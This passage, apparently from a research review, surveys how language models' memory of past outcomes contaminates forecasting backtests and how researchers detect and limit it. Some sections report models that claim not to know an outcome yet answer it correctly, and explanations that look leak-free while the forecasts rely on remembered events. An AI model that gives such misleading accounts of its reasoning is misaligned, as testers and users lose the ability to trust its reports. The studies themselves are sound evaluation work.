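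Zhang and Stadie divided the jump of 0.052 into 0.025 from memory, 0.015 from a change in the penalty from the lean, and 0.012 that also appeared in the uncontaminated copy. None of the three parts is statistically significant, so the division is approximate.

A jump in a real model is therefore best read as the total effect of contamination around the cutoff, including harm to later forecasts. Subtracting the whole jump from the model's score could overcorrect. Subtracting half would also be unreliable, because the ratio depends on the planted documents. Their uniform style probably made the lean stronger than ordinary training would.

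### Audits of released models

Zhang and Stadie applied the boundary test to four leading models. They measured how each tested model's advantage over two comparison models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, changed at the tested model's documented cutoff. A positive jump means the advantage was larger on questions that resolved before the cutoff.

| Model | Documented cutoff | Jump in Brier score | 95% interval | Smallest effect the test would usually detect |
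| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to +0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | +0.022 | −0.092 to +0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to +0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | +0.034 | −0.007 to +0.070 | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is statistically significant, but the models could still be contaminated. The contaminated Qwen copy had a jump of 0.052, below every detection limit in the table, even after training on as many as 64 documents about a question.

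A different comparison did find a jump for GPT-5.5. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts of past events with archived forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. The archived forecasts came from ForecastBench and were submitted before the questions resolved, so the earlier models could not have remembered the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

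The two estimates for GPT-5.5 can differ because MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have January 2026 cutoffs and may have memorised some of the same outcomes. If so, comparing GPT-5.5 with them would hide part of its inflation. The comparison between developers is also noisier.

The larger estimate still depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, compared with 339 from after it. Windows of 60 and 120 days gave significant jumps of 0.087 and 0.061. Restricting the archived forecasts to similar lead times raised the estimate to 0.108, but Zhang and Stadie chose this restriction after noticing an imbalance in the data.

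The checks also produced some jumps that no cutoff could explain, including a significant one of 0.030 at 1 April 2026. The largest was 0.048. The method's real margin of error is therefore probably wider than the 95% interval, although the lower end of that interval, 0.057, is above all of these false jumps.

The archived forecasts also came from a different testing procedure, which could have affected the results. To check, Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek-V3.1's retrospective forecasts with its own archived ones at the December 2025 boundary, well after its cutoff. The jump was 0.031, with an interval of −0.019 to +0.328, which is too wide to rule out an effect from the change in procedure.

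Published cutoffs are accurate only to about a month, so Zhang and Stadie also moved the assumed boundary. The jump fell to 0.037 when they moved it 30 days later and to 0.005 at 60 days later, both close to the values predicted for a single cutoff in December 2025. Moving the boundary 30 days earlier gave an inconclusive result. Moving it 60 days earlier gave a result that did not match the prediction, but left only 18 questions before the boundary.

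Overall, the evidence favours some contamination in GPT-5.5 near its cutoff, but it does not establish how much to subtract from the model's score on older questions. GPT-5.4 showed no significant jump in the same comparison with archived forecasts (estimate 0.037, interval −0.015 to +0.158).

Another audit measured how the scores of five models (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3) changed around July 2025, then subtracted the change in GPT-5's scores. The resulting estimates ranged from −0.034 to +0.020, and none was significantly positive. Two were significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5 may have been a poor match and that subtracting its change removed too much.

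The detection limits here were 0.046 to 0.098, again well above the average inflation of 0.024 in the planted experiment. The test could also miss inflation in Qwen3.5 because its cutoff is documented only as 2026. Its training period could cover questions on both sides of July 2025, and equal inflation on both sides would cancel out.

### Checking the method on coding problems

Repeated null results could also mean that the boundary test cannot detect contamination in released models. Zhang and Stadie therefore tried it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with known release dates, using older models that other evidence suggested were contaminated. They compared each model's success rate with that of models with 2025 cutoffs, which could have seen problems from before and after the boundary.

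The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a jump of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other five dates in the main comparison.

Adjusting for problem difficulty barely changed GPT-4o's result, though that result was significant only with windows of at least 160 days on each side of the cutoff. The same adjustment reduced Claude's result to 7.9 points, with an interval that just included zero. Nobody knows how much memory inflated either model's score, so this check shows that the method can find a plausible signal, but not whether it estimates the inflation accurately.

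Newer models did not reproduce the pattern. GPT-5 Mini and a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 had jumps close to zero, and a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 had a positive but inconclusive jump at its own cutoff. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 did on later problems. That violates the method's assumption, so the result is not evidence that GPT-5 was free of contamination.

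SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, is a form of historical replay because models must fix old bugs in public software, starting from the code as it stood before the human fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites flawed tests and contamination. In one example of contamination, GPT-5.2 used its knowledge of later release notes to identify a feature that the task description had not mentioned.

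## Measuring what a model remembers and where its knowledge ends

Looking for a change in scores at the cutoff takes hundreds of forecasts, and on released models it has mostly given inconclusive results. It takes less work to test a model's memory directly, by asking it for past facts or measuring how well it predicts old text. These tests can show that a model learned later information, but not that the information improved a particular forecast.

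### Locating the end of a model's knowledge

An early method used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the words of a text. Low perplexity suggests that the model saw the text, or something close to it, in training. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They took the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity for a model as that model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

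Models trained only on the Pile, a public text collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, matched their documentation, with their lowest perplexity on text from that month. But RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, had its lowest perplexity on text from mid-2019, even though its training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. When Cheng and colleagues searched that training text, they found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were older versions. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain a lot of old material. Deduplication software had missed copies with trivial differences, such as spacing.

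This kind of effective cutoff is the date of the version of a source that the model predicts best, which can be much earlier than the last events it knows about. RedPajama trained on articles from 2023, so a tester would be wrong to treat everything after mid-2019 as clean. The method also requires the model's word probabilities, so it works mainly on open models.

Quizzes about news events come closer to what a tester needs. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The questions were chosen so that their answers would have been hard to predict. Another model graded each response from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score dropped abruptly.

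Scores for xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, consistent with its stated cutoff of November 2024. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, although its stated cutoff was July 2024. Asking the models for their cutoffs did not help, because the answer from GPT-OSS-120B was September 2021 and the date from Grok-4 was about a year too early.

Refusals complicate these results because developers often train models to decline questions about events after a declared date. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after its last drop, in December 2024. A model may refuse a question it could answer, so a quiz can place the end of its knowledge too early.

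Many models also had more than one drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops correspond to different phases of training, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have received its main training text up to early 2023 and selective updates later. But in their results, at least eleven models from nine developers have a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies stopped collecting text in the same week. A change in the questions, or in the news coverage available for training, would be a simpler explanation.

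### Recalling the figures themselves

Financial backtests often depend on exact numbers, and models remember many of these too. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the values of economic series on given dates. For dates before its October 2023 cutoff, the model gave some S&P 500 closing levels exactly and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. It also recalled quarterly growth figures and dated major front-page headlines almost perfectly. It recalled share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods. The researchers found no recall after the cutoff.

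Telling the model to ignore later information did not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. For quarters after its real cutoff, accuracy was 40%, though fewer than ten such quarters existed at the time.

Recall may also affect research that never asks a model for a forecast. Researchers often feed embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, into their own statistical models. Lopez-Lira and colleagues computed embeddings for unfinished sentences that named a statistic and a date but left out the value. The embeddings helped predict inflation and unemployment. This is weaker evidence than exact recall, because an embedding that captures only the date could help a regression follow a slow-moving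 series.

A model that fails to recall a fact may still have stored it, since a differently worded question might retrieve it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat measured recall as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

Crane, Karra and Soto studied models' memory of economic statistics for the Federal Reserve in *Total Recall?* (2025). Statistical agencies revise their figures after first publishing them, and according to Jia, the study showed that models mix up the original and revised figures. *MemGuard-Alpha* describes a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled roughly when statistics were released but were sometimes wrong by several days. A model that misremembers a release date could treat a figure as public before it was published.

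### Asking with only a name and a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tried to connect recall to forecasting. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a company's name, its stock-market ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, called Lookahead Propensity or LAP, is the total probability that the model gives to the first two answers:

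LAP = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020, for example, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, ticker and that date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

A high LAP shows only that the model commits to an answer, which might be wrong. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicted actual returns on 91,357 company-days from 2012 to 2023. It did, but only in the half of the sample with higher LAP. Because the question contained no news, this is good evidence that the model remembered something about what happened.

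They then gave the model a news headline and asked whether it was good, bad or neutral for the share price. Their theory writes the resulting forecast as

F = μ + γLε

where μ and ε are the predictable and unpredictable parts of the outcome, as in Sarkar and Vafa's work. L is how strongly the model remembers that company and date, which LAP is meant to measure. The remaining term, γ, is how much of that memory enters the forecast. If γ is zero, the model may remember a great deal without its forecasts benefiting.

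The test regresses the actual return on the forecast, LAP and their product. A positive coefficient on the product means that forecasts predict returns better where recall is stronger. Each step up the forecast scale from bad to neutral to good went with a next-day return that was 0.14 percentage points higher for company-days with a LAP of zero, and 0.30 points higher for those with a LAP of one. A similar test on forecasts of companies' investment spending, based on 106,994 earnings calls, also gave a positive result, but it only just reached significance.

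The coefficient cannot say how large the contamination is, and the formula shows why. Write V for the variance of μ and σ² for the variance of ε. For company-days with the same L, the slope relating outcomes to forecasts is

(V + γLσ²) / (V + γ²L²σ²)

If V and σ² are equal, the slope is 1 when the model uses no memory (γL = 0), about 1.21 when γL is 0.4, and 1 again when γL is 1. A forecast that perfectly reproduces the outcome therefore has the same slope as one made without memory. Gao and colleagues assume that the slope rises with LAP over the range in their data. A tester can check this by estimating the slope separately for different levels of LAP.

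An explanation that is harder to dismiss is that headlines from heavily reported days, which models remember best, may also be more informative about returns. Forecasts would then be more accurate at high LAP even if the model never used its memory. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on data from 2024, after the model's stated cutoff, and the effect was no longer significant. But LAP was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 queries that year, which left almost no variation for testing either explanation.

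That fall links LAP to the training period, but it may partly reflect training to answer "unknown" for later dates, as with the refusals in news quizzes.

### When a date changes the answer

Jia adapted the LAP query for models whose probabilities are not available by asking each question 20 times and counting the answers. The adapted test also checks whether the recalled direction is correct more often than chance. Llama 3.1 70B was right for 68% of months, but three smaller Llama models scored between 43% and 50%. The smaller models named a direction even though they did no better than chance, so any cutoff estimated from their answers would be meaningless.

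Jia's main experiment tested models' behaviour rather than their recall. Jia gave models a month's economic data and asked for eight trading ideas. The score was the share of bearish ideas (bets on falling prices) in 11 crisis months minus the share in 36 calm months. One version of the prompt removed the date and other clues to it, and another restored only the date. If restoring the date raises the score, the model is using information about the period from its training as well as the data in the prompt.

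Another version attached a false date, 66 months from the true one. If the same pessimism appears when the false date is attached to unrelated data, the data cannot be causing it. The restored and false dates both had significant effects in all six models from 2026 and in four of five from 2025. Neither had a significant effect in the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect of restoring the date.

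Llama 3.1 70B, one of those three, recalled market outcomes only up to the cutoff Meta had reported, but supplying the date did not measurably change its trading ideas. A positive recall test is therefore not enough to show that memory affects a given task.

These results can also depend on how someone runs the model. Jia found that changing the numerical precision of one model's weights shifted the estimated effect of the date enough to fail a stability check. An audit of one installation may therefore not apply to another installation of the same model.

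### What models know and what they claim to know

Some testers ask a model whether it already knows an outcome and keep the question only if it answers no. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. It contains 1,353 economic statistics, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate target. They scored answers against the figures as first published.

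Economic figures often barely change from month to month, so a model can be right by repeating the last value it knows. When measuring knowledge, Qian and colleagues excluded the 47% of numerical facts on which this strategy would succeed. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so a model could score well by always choosing "unchanged". To prevent this, they averaged its accuracy on rises, cuts and no change. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

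Each fact appeared in three tasks. For US inflation in June 2023, the model first had to choose among 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. The second task offered each figure twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, and used two wordings, "recall" and "predict". The third repeated the "predict" wording but added an instruction to assume the date was 31 May 2023.

| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know, "recall" wording | Claims to know, before and after a past date | Accuracy, before and after a past date |
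| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

GPT-5's 76% includes some lucky guesses. If it knew some facts and guessed the rest with 27% accuracy, it would have known about 67% of all the facts, still far more than the 38% it claimed to know. However, Qian and colleagues measured claims on all 2,226 facts, not just the controlled ones. The same adjustment reduces the gap between known and claimed facts to about ten points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to know more than it did.

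Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date nearly eliminated its claims of knowledge but hardly affected its accuracy. When asked this way to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021, it said it did not know the outcome but chose the correct price, $55.51. In a backtest, that answer would look like a very good forecast. The effect on claims also varies by model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often when given a date instruction.

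Filtering by the model's own claims does not solve the problem either. GPT-5 disclaimed 46% of the controlled facts from the period its measured knowledge covered, but its accuracy on those disclaimed facts was 75%, compared with 33% on disclaimed facts from after that period. The filter worked better for Llama-3.3-70B, whose accuracy on disclaimed facts was 31%, but it discarded 78% of the facts from the covered period.

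A multiple-choice test also makes partial knowledge look like exact recall. A model that roughly remembers Intel's share price in early 2021 could pick the right option even if it couldn't state the price unaided. This distinction matters little in a backtest, because even a rough memory of later prices is contamination.

### One model with several cutoffs

Qian and colleagues placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above a threshold halfway between chance and the model's 2015–2020 accuracy. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's ended in mid-2021, more than two years before its stated cutoff, although its claims of knowledge extended to early 2023.

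Other tests of the same Llama model give later dates.

| Evidence about Llama-3.3-70B | Where knowledge appears to end |
| --- | --- |
| Exact financial facts (Qian and colleagues) | Second quarter of 2021 |
| The model's claims to know those facts (Qian and colleagues) | First quarter of 2023 |
| News questions (Pęzik and colleagues) | Drops in February and September 2023 |
| Direction of share prices (Gao and colleagues) | Between 2023 and 2024 |
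| Meta's stated cutoff | December 2023 |

Each of these dates can be a reasonable answer to a different question. A model probably needs to see a share price many times to remember it exactly, whereas a few articles may be enough for it to learn that a company had a terrible year. Less text about recent months exists at the time of training, so a model's knowledge of exact figures may end earlier than its knowledge of major events.

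Qian and colleagues recommend running backtests only on periods after a model's measured boundary, with a margin for error. For Llama-3.3-70B, that rule could allow tests set in 2022, even though the model partly remembers that year's news and share-price movements. A model with an early boundary for one kind of fact may still know other kinds of facts from later periods. Unless the tester has probed everything that could help with the task, it is safer to start from the latest date given by any of the measurements or by the developer.

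### Why chance is the wrong baseline

Most of these tests compare a model with random guessing. *Reading or Remembering?* shows that a model that doesn't know an outcome can do better than random guessing. It gave models a quarter from 2000 to 2024 and asked only whether the first official estimate of annualized US economic growth was above or below 2%.

The paper measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen quarter with growth above 2% than to a randomly chosen quarter with growth below 2%. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

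The paper's controls without memory were small date-limited models from the ChronoGPT family. The version whose training data ends in 2011 had an AUC of 0.64 over all 100 quarters and 0.60 on those from 2012 to 2024, whose outcomes it could not have known. A model can score above 0.5 without memory if its answers happen to lean towards "above" for dates in decades when growth was usually strong. A tester who assumed a baseline of 0.5 would take an AUC of 0.60 as a sign of slight memory.

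A fairer comparison used, for each question, the ChronoGPT version whose training data ended before the year in question. This combination scored 0.48, while seven modern open models scored from 0.66 to 0.83. Six of the seven were significantly better than the combination after correction for multiple comparisons. But within a single year, the modern models' AUCs were only 0.53 to 0.62 after an adjustment for answering habits tied to words such as "first quarter". The models may have remembered which years were strong without remembering individual quarters.

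A second probe used questions about whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, but it failed because of the baseline problem. The modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95. DatedGPT, another family of date-limited models, scored 0.79 on 31 decisions whose outcomes could not have been in its training data, so even a fairly high score could come from something other than memory. The paper could not explain DatedGPT's score and drew no conclusion from the probe.

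Qian and colleagues' results have a similar baseline problem. The four main models correctly answered 29% to 39% of questions about facts dated after their measured boundaries, compared with a chance rate of 27%. Accuracy on those later facts is a better guide than the chance rate to what a model can achieve by guessing intelligently. Using it as the baseline does not change the conclusion about GPT-5, which scored 83% on earlier facts and 39% on later ones, but the gap for GPT-4o is much smaller, with scores of 48% and 33%.

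### Testing whether a model saw a document

Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. One common method, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least predictable words in the text, often the bottom 20%. A text from the training data should contain fewer words with very low probabilities.

Historical documents violate an assumption behind this test, because the texts a model was trained on and those it was not usually come from different periods, and language changes. *Reading or Remembering?* applied such scores to 429 statements and meeting minutes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. For the ChronoGPT models, average word probability usually made documents from before the cutoff look less familiar than those from after it, because the committee's style had changed over the decades.

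The paper could check the answers for another model, OLMo-2, because that model's main training text is public and searchable. A search for distinctive 14-word passages from each document found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released from 2023 onwards. The latest document found was from 2 November 2022, although the developer gives a cutoff of December 2023.

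When the paper compared only documents of the same kind from the same year, Min-K% separated those in OLMo-2's training text from those outside it with an AUC of 0.54, which is not distinguishable from chance. Without this restriction, the AUC was 0.77, but it mainly reflected the difference between two kinds of document, because the training text contained nearly all the short statements and far fewer of the minutes.

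Even a perfect membership test would miss much of the contamination in a backtest, because a model can learn the outcome from other articles without having seen the document being tested. Searching for exact passages has the same weakness, though it gives a firm date for when one type of document stops appearing.

### From memory to a better forecast

*Reading or Remembering?* then tested whether memory improved a realistic forecast, an estimate of US economic growth in the current quarter before the official figure came out. A language model scored the latest Federal Reserve document on five matters, such as inflation risk and uncertainty, and a statistical model combined those scores with eleven economic indicators. The statistical model made 150 monthly estimates covering 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, using only the data available at the time.

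The paper compared readings by models that could have known the outcomes with readings by the ChronoGPT versions that could not. The differences in forecast error ranged from 0.9% worse to 3.4% better, and none were statistically significant. But the comparison could reliably detect only an improvement of at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed a gain of a few percent.

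If precision improves with the square root of the sample size, detecting a 3% gain would take more than eight times as many quarters, or about a century of data. The estimates also depended heavily on the pandemic years. Every model that might have remembered outcomes did slightly worse than the controls when 2021 was excluded, but as well or better, by up to 7.7%, when 2020 was excluded.

Memory could also have done little to improve accuracy here, because the model's knowledge could affect the forecast only through five scores about a document, and the documents themselves added no detectable accuracy. Gao and colleagues used a much larger sample and asked the model directly whether news was good for a share price. They found the largest effect where recall was strongest, though unusually informative headlines on heavily reported days could explain part of it.

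So a model can recall many outcomes even when a forecasting test finds no benefit from that recall. The recall may not affect the task, or the gain may be too small to detect.

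## Instructing or training a model to ignore later events

The simplest remedy for temporal contamination is an instruction in the prompt, such as "use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023". The FinDendro results cast doubt on this remedy, because a date instruction hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy. Stronger remedies check the dates in a model's written reasons or train the model to cite only evidence from before the as-of date. Unlike with methods that hide names or adjust output probabilities, the model can still recall later events under all of these remedies, so they depend on it not using that information.

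### Pretended and real ignorance

Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these questions, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and 276 resolved after the latest. If the instruction worked, a model would score the same on the older questions, where it had to pretend not to know the outcome, as on the newer ones, where it did not know the outcome.

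The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. The remaining difference was 0.064 for the six models that the paper classes as ordinary and 0.086 for three reasoning models. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

The two groups contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty could create a gap even if the model remembered nothing. If the newer questions were harder by 0.03, for example, memory would explain only 0.034 of the 0.064 gap. Li and colleagues therefore compared the groups using early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of about a sixth of the smaller gap.

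The comparison with human forecasters also doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. Every model had the same as-of date, so the older questions concerned roughly the next 15 months, while the newer ones concerned events at least two years away. A model that fully ignored later events would probably do worse on the newer questions. The Metaculus users didn't have this handicap because they forecast within two weeks of each question's opening.

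A comparison on shared questions is more convincing. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covers that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither model could have known. Difficulty cannot explain the gap, but DeepSeek's more recent background knowledge could explain some of it. The study is good evidence that the instruction fails, but weaker evidence of how much knowledge of later events still inflates performance.

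### Reasoning step by step

Li and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. Without a date instruction, this made forecasts worse on the older questions and better on the newer ones, perhaps because it interrupted direct recall. With the instruction, it helped very little. The gap went from 0.064 to 0.067 for the ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models.

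An automated audit nevertheless found no later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' written explanations and 98.2% of the other models'. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, teaches it to write acceptable reasons for an outcome it already knows. Their experiment does not test this explanation. The reasoning group had only three models, so its larger gap could simply reflect better memory. The paper also classes two GPT-OSS models as non-reasoning, although OpenAI released them as reasoning models.

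*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reached a more favourable result for reasoning models with a simpler test. It offered models two answers, one correct at the pretended date and one correct later, and counted a success when the date instruction made the model switch to the earlier answer. For facts the question asked about directly, such as who is president, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B switched about 82.5% of the time. On a separate test of words whose meanings had changed, the success rate was about 70%, but a response only had to move closer to the older meaning to pass.

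The success rate fell to 19.2% when the later event affected the answer but was not part of the question. For example, a model told to answer as of 2018 should say that Tokyo would host the Olympics in 2020, the scheduled year. If it answers 2021, it is using information about the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Answers to forecasting questions often depend on unmentioned later events in this way.

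Two reasoning models did much better on these causal questions. DeepSeek-R1 switched on 70–72% of them and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, compared with 13–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompts with a recall step, again mostly on causal questions.

These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. A model that has learned that the Games took place in 2021 can infer that the tester wants the originally scheduled year, and it passes by answering 2020. A probability forecast has no such earlier answer to repeat, so the model would have to estimate how confident it would have been had it not learned the outcome.

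### Four tasks for catching leaks

Liu and colleagues designed the ExAnte benchmark to detect leaks in individual answers. For share prices and news events, they first asked each model for the answer with no date restriction and kept only the cases it could recall. They then told the model to answer as of an earlier date, using several different prompts. In the self-check condition, the model reviewed its first answer and answered again if the first had used later information. The table gives the range of leakage rates across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024.

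| Task | What counts as a leak | Date only | Instruction to ignore later information | Self-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a share price one year ahead | A price within 3% of the real one | 36–87% | 6–44% | 5–26% |
| Date an unforeseeable event one week ahead | The correct date | 60–97% | 27–98% | 3–34% |
| List facts about a topic | A fact found only in the later Wikipedia article | 13–20% | 10–21% | 13–23% |
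| List notable research papers | A paper published on or after the as-of date | 66–82% | 77–86% | 39–81% |

A model can have a low leakage rate without making a sensible forecast from older information. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's share-price leaks from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its forecasts and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. The model seems to have avoided the right price partly by giving implausible ones. The high rates for research papers may overstate the use of hindsight, because a model that misremembers the month can list an August paper under a July date.

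Leaks were more common when the event was close to the as-of date. With only a date in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the correct date for 67% of events one week away and 12% of events one year away. An instruction that looks adequate in a long-range test may therefore fail in a short-range one.

### Changing only the date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal questions by keeping the economic figures the same and changing only the date, much as Jia did with trading ideas. One prompt sets the date as 15 May 2005, gives the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. Another gives the same figures but sets the date as 15 February 2030. Both tell the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002, apart from the figures supplied. A model that follows this instruction should give similar forecasts in both cases,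 because both dates are well after the cutoff.

The researchers repeated this for 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts per prompt. Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed on interest rates, inflation and growth. The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

Given the figures for November 2008, all three models forecast lower values when the prompt used the real date than when it used a fake date in 2030. They usually interpreted the figures as the start of a recession with the 2008 date, but emphasized inflation more with the 2030 date. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often seemed logical and mentioned nothing forbidden, so only the comparison with 2030 gave a reason to suspect that they relied on knowledge of later events.

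A model can fail this test without having hindsight. It might react to the date itself, for example by giving different forecasts for May and February. Eliseev and Seleznev compared several future dates with one another and found some effects of this kind, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3, but most were much smaller than the differences between real and fake dates. A model might also use its knowledge of 2006 to 2008 in the November 2008 forecast, which breaks the instruction, but a real forecaster at the time would have had the same knowledge.

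In a second version of the test, the forbidden period began at the forecast date. All three models failed again, though they may legitimately know more about the real 2008 than about an imaginary 2030. But Qwen3 showed clear hindsight in one forecast set in August 2008, citing the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. The tests detect a change in forecasts but do not measure how much accuracy a model gains from it. Eliseev and Seleznev also warn that passing would not prove a model free of bias.

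### Scoring the claims behind a forecast

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) looks for leaks in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. The method splits these reasons into single checkable claims and estimates when the public could first have known each one. It passes timeless facts automatically and fails statements of the outcome or its consequences. For the other claims, a language model judges whether the stated date is plausible, and a web search checks the doubtful ones.

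The method then uses the Shapley value to measure how much each claim influenced the forecast. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. A claim's Shapley value is how much revealing it to the model improves the forecast's score, averaged over every possible order of revealing the claims one at a time.

Suppose a model must forecast whether US regulators would sanction Elon Musk for a 2018 tweet about buying out Tesla. At the as-of date, it was public that regulators had opened an investigation (claim A), but not that Musk had paid a $20 million fine (claim B). In this invented example, A alone improves the score by 0.10, B alone by 0.40, and both by 0.44.

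| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| B, then A | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total value, ignoring any minus signs. Here it is 0.37 / (0.07 + 0.37), or 84%, although only half of the claims leaked. With 20 claims there are more than a million possible subsets, so the method estimates the values from a sample of them.

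The Musk question comes from the paper's own test. Qwen3.5-35B gave seven claims for its forecast as of 1 September 2018, and the four leaked ones accounted for 46% of the influence. The model had dated the settlement to late August, but according to the check, it became public on 29 September.

TimeSPEC, the forecasting system in the same paper, uses these date checks to remove leaks before the final forecast:

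1. The model searches for documents from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervising model splits the reasons into claims and rejects any that became public too late.
3. If it rejects a claim, the forecasting model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check.
4. The forecasting model receives only the question and the approved claims, and makes the final forecast.

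TimeSPEC had leakage rates of 0.8% to 1.8% across three models on 1,942 older questions, compared with 4.7% to 13.1% when the same models used search without the checks. Accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

The loss was larger on some specialised tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.111 lower than with unchecked search when ranking shares during the first months of the pandemic, 0.194 lower when predicting basketball salaries, and 0.017 lower when predicting US Supreme Court rulings. Zhang and colleagues interpret these losses as the part of the model's apparent skill that came from contamination.

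One of the paper's examples shows why the lost accuracy can overstate the effect of removing leaks. A week before the basketball player Kevin Durant signed a contract worth $41.06 million a year, TimeSPEC would have predicted $29.5 million. The paper calls this error honest, but it also lists a maximum salary of about $39.9 million for a player of Durant's experience among the facts available at the time. A good forecaster with no hindsight could have come much closer, so some of the lost accuracy is due to poor forecasting.

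### Training a model to respect the date

TimeSPEC has to repeat its checks for every new forecast. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models to choose evidence by date. They argue that a model needs to learn when it may use later events, rather than forget them. The same fact can be legitimate evidence in one test and a leak in another with an earlier as-of date, so deleting it from the model would not help.

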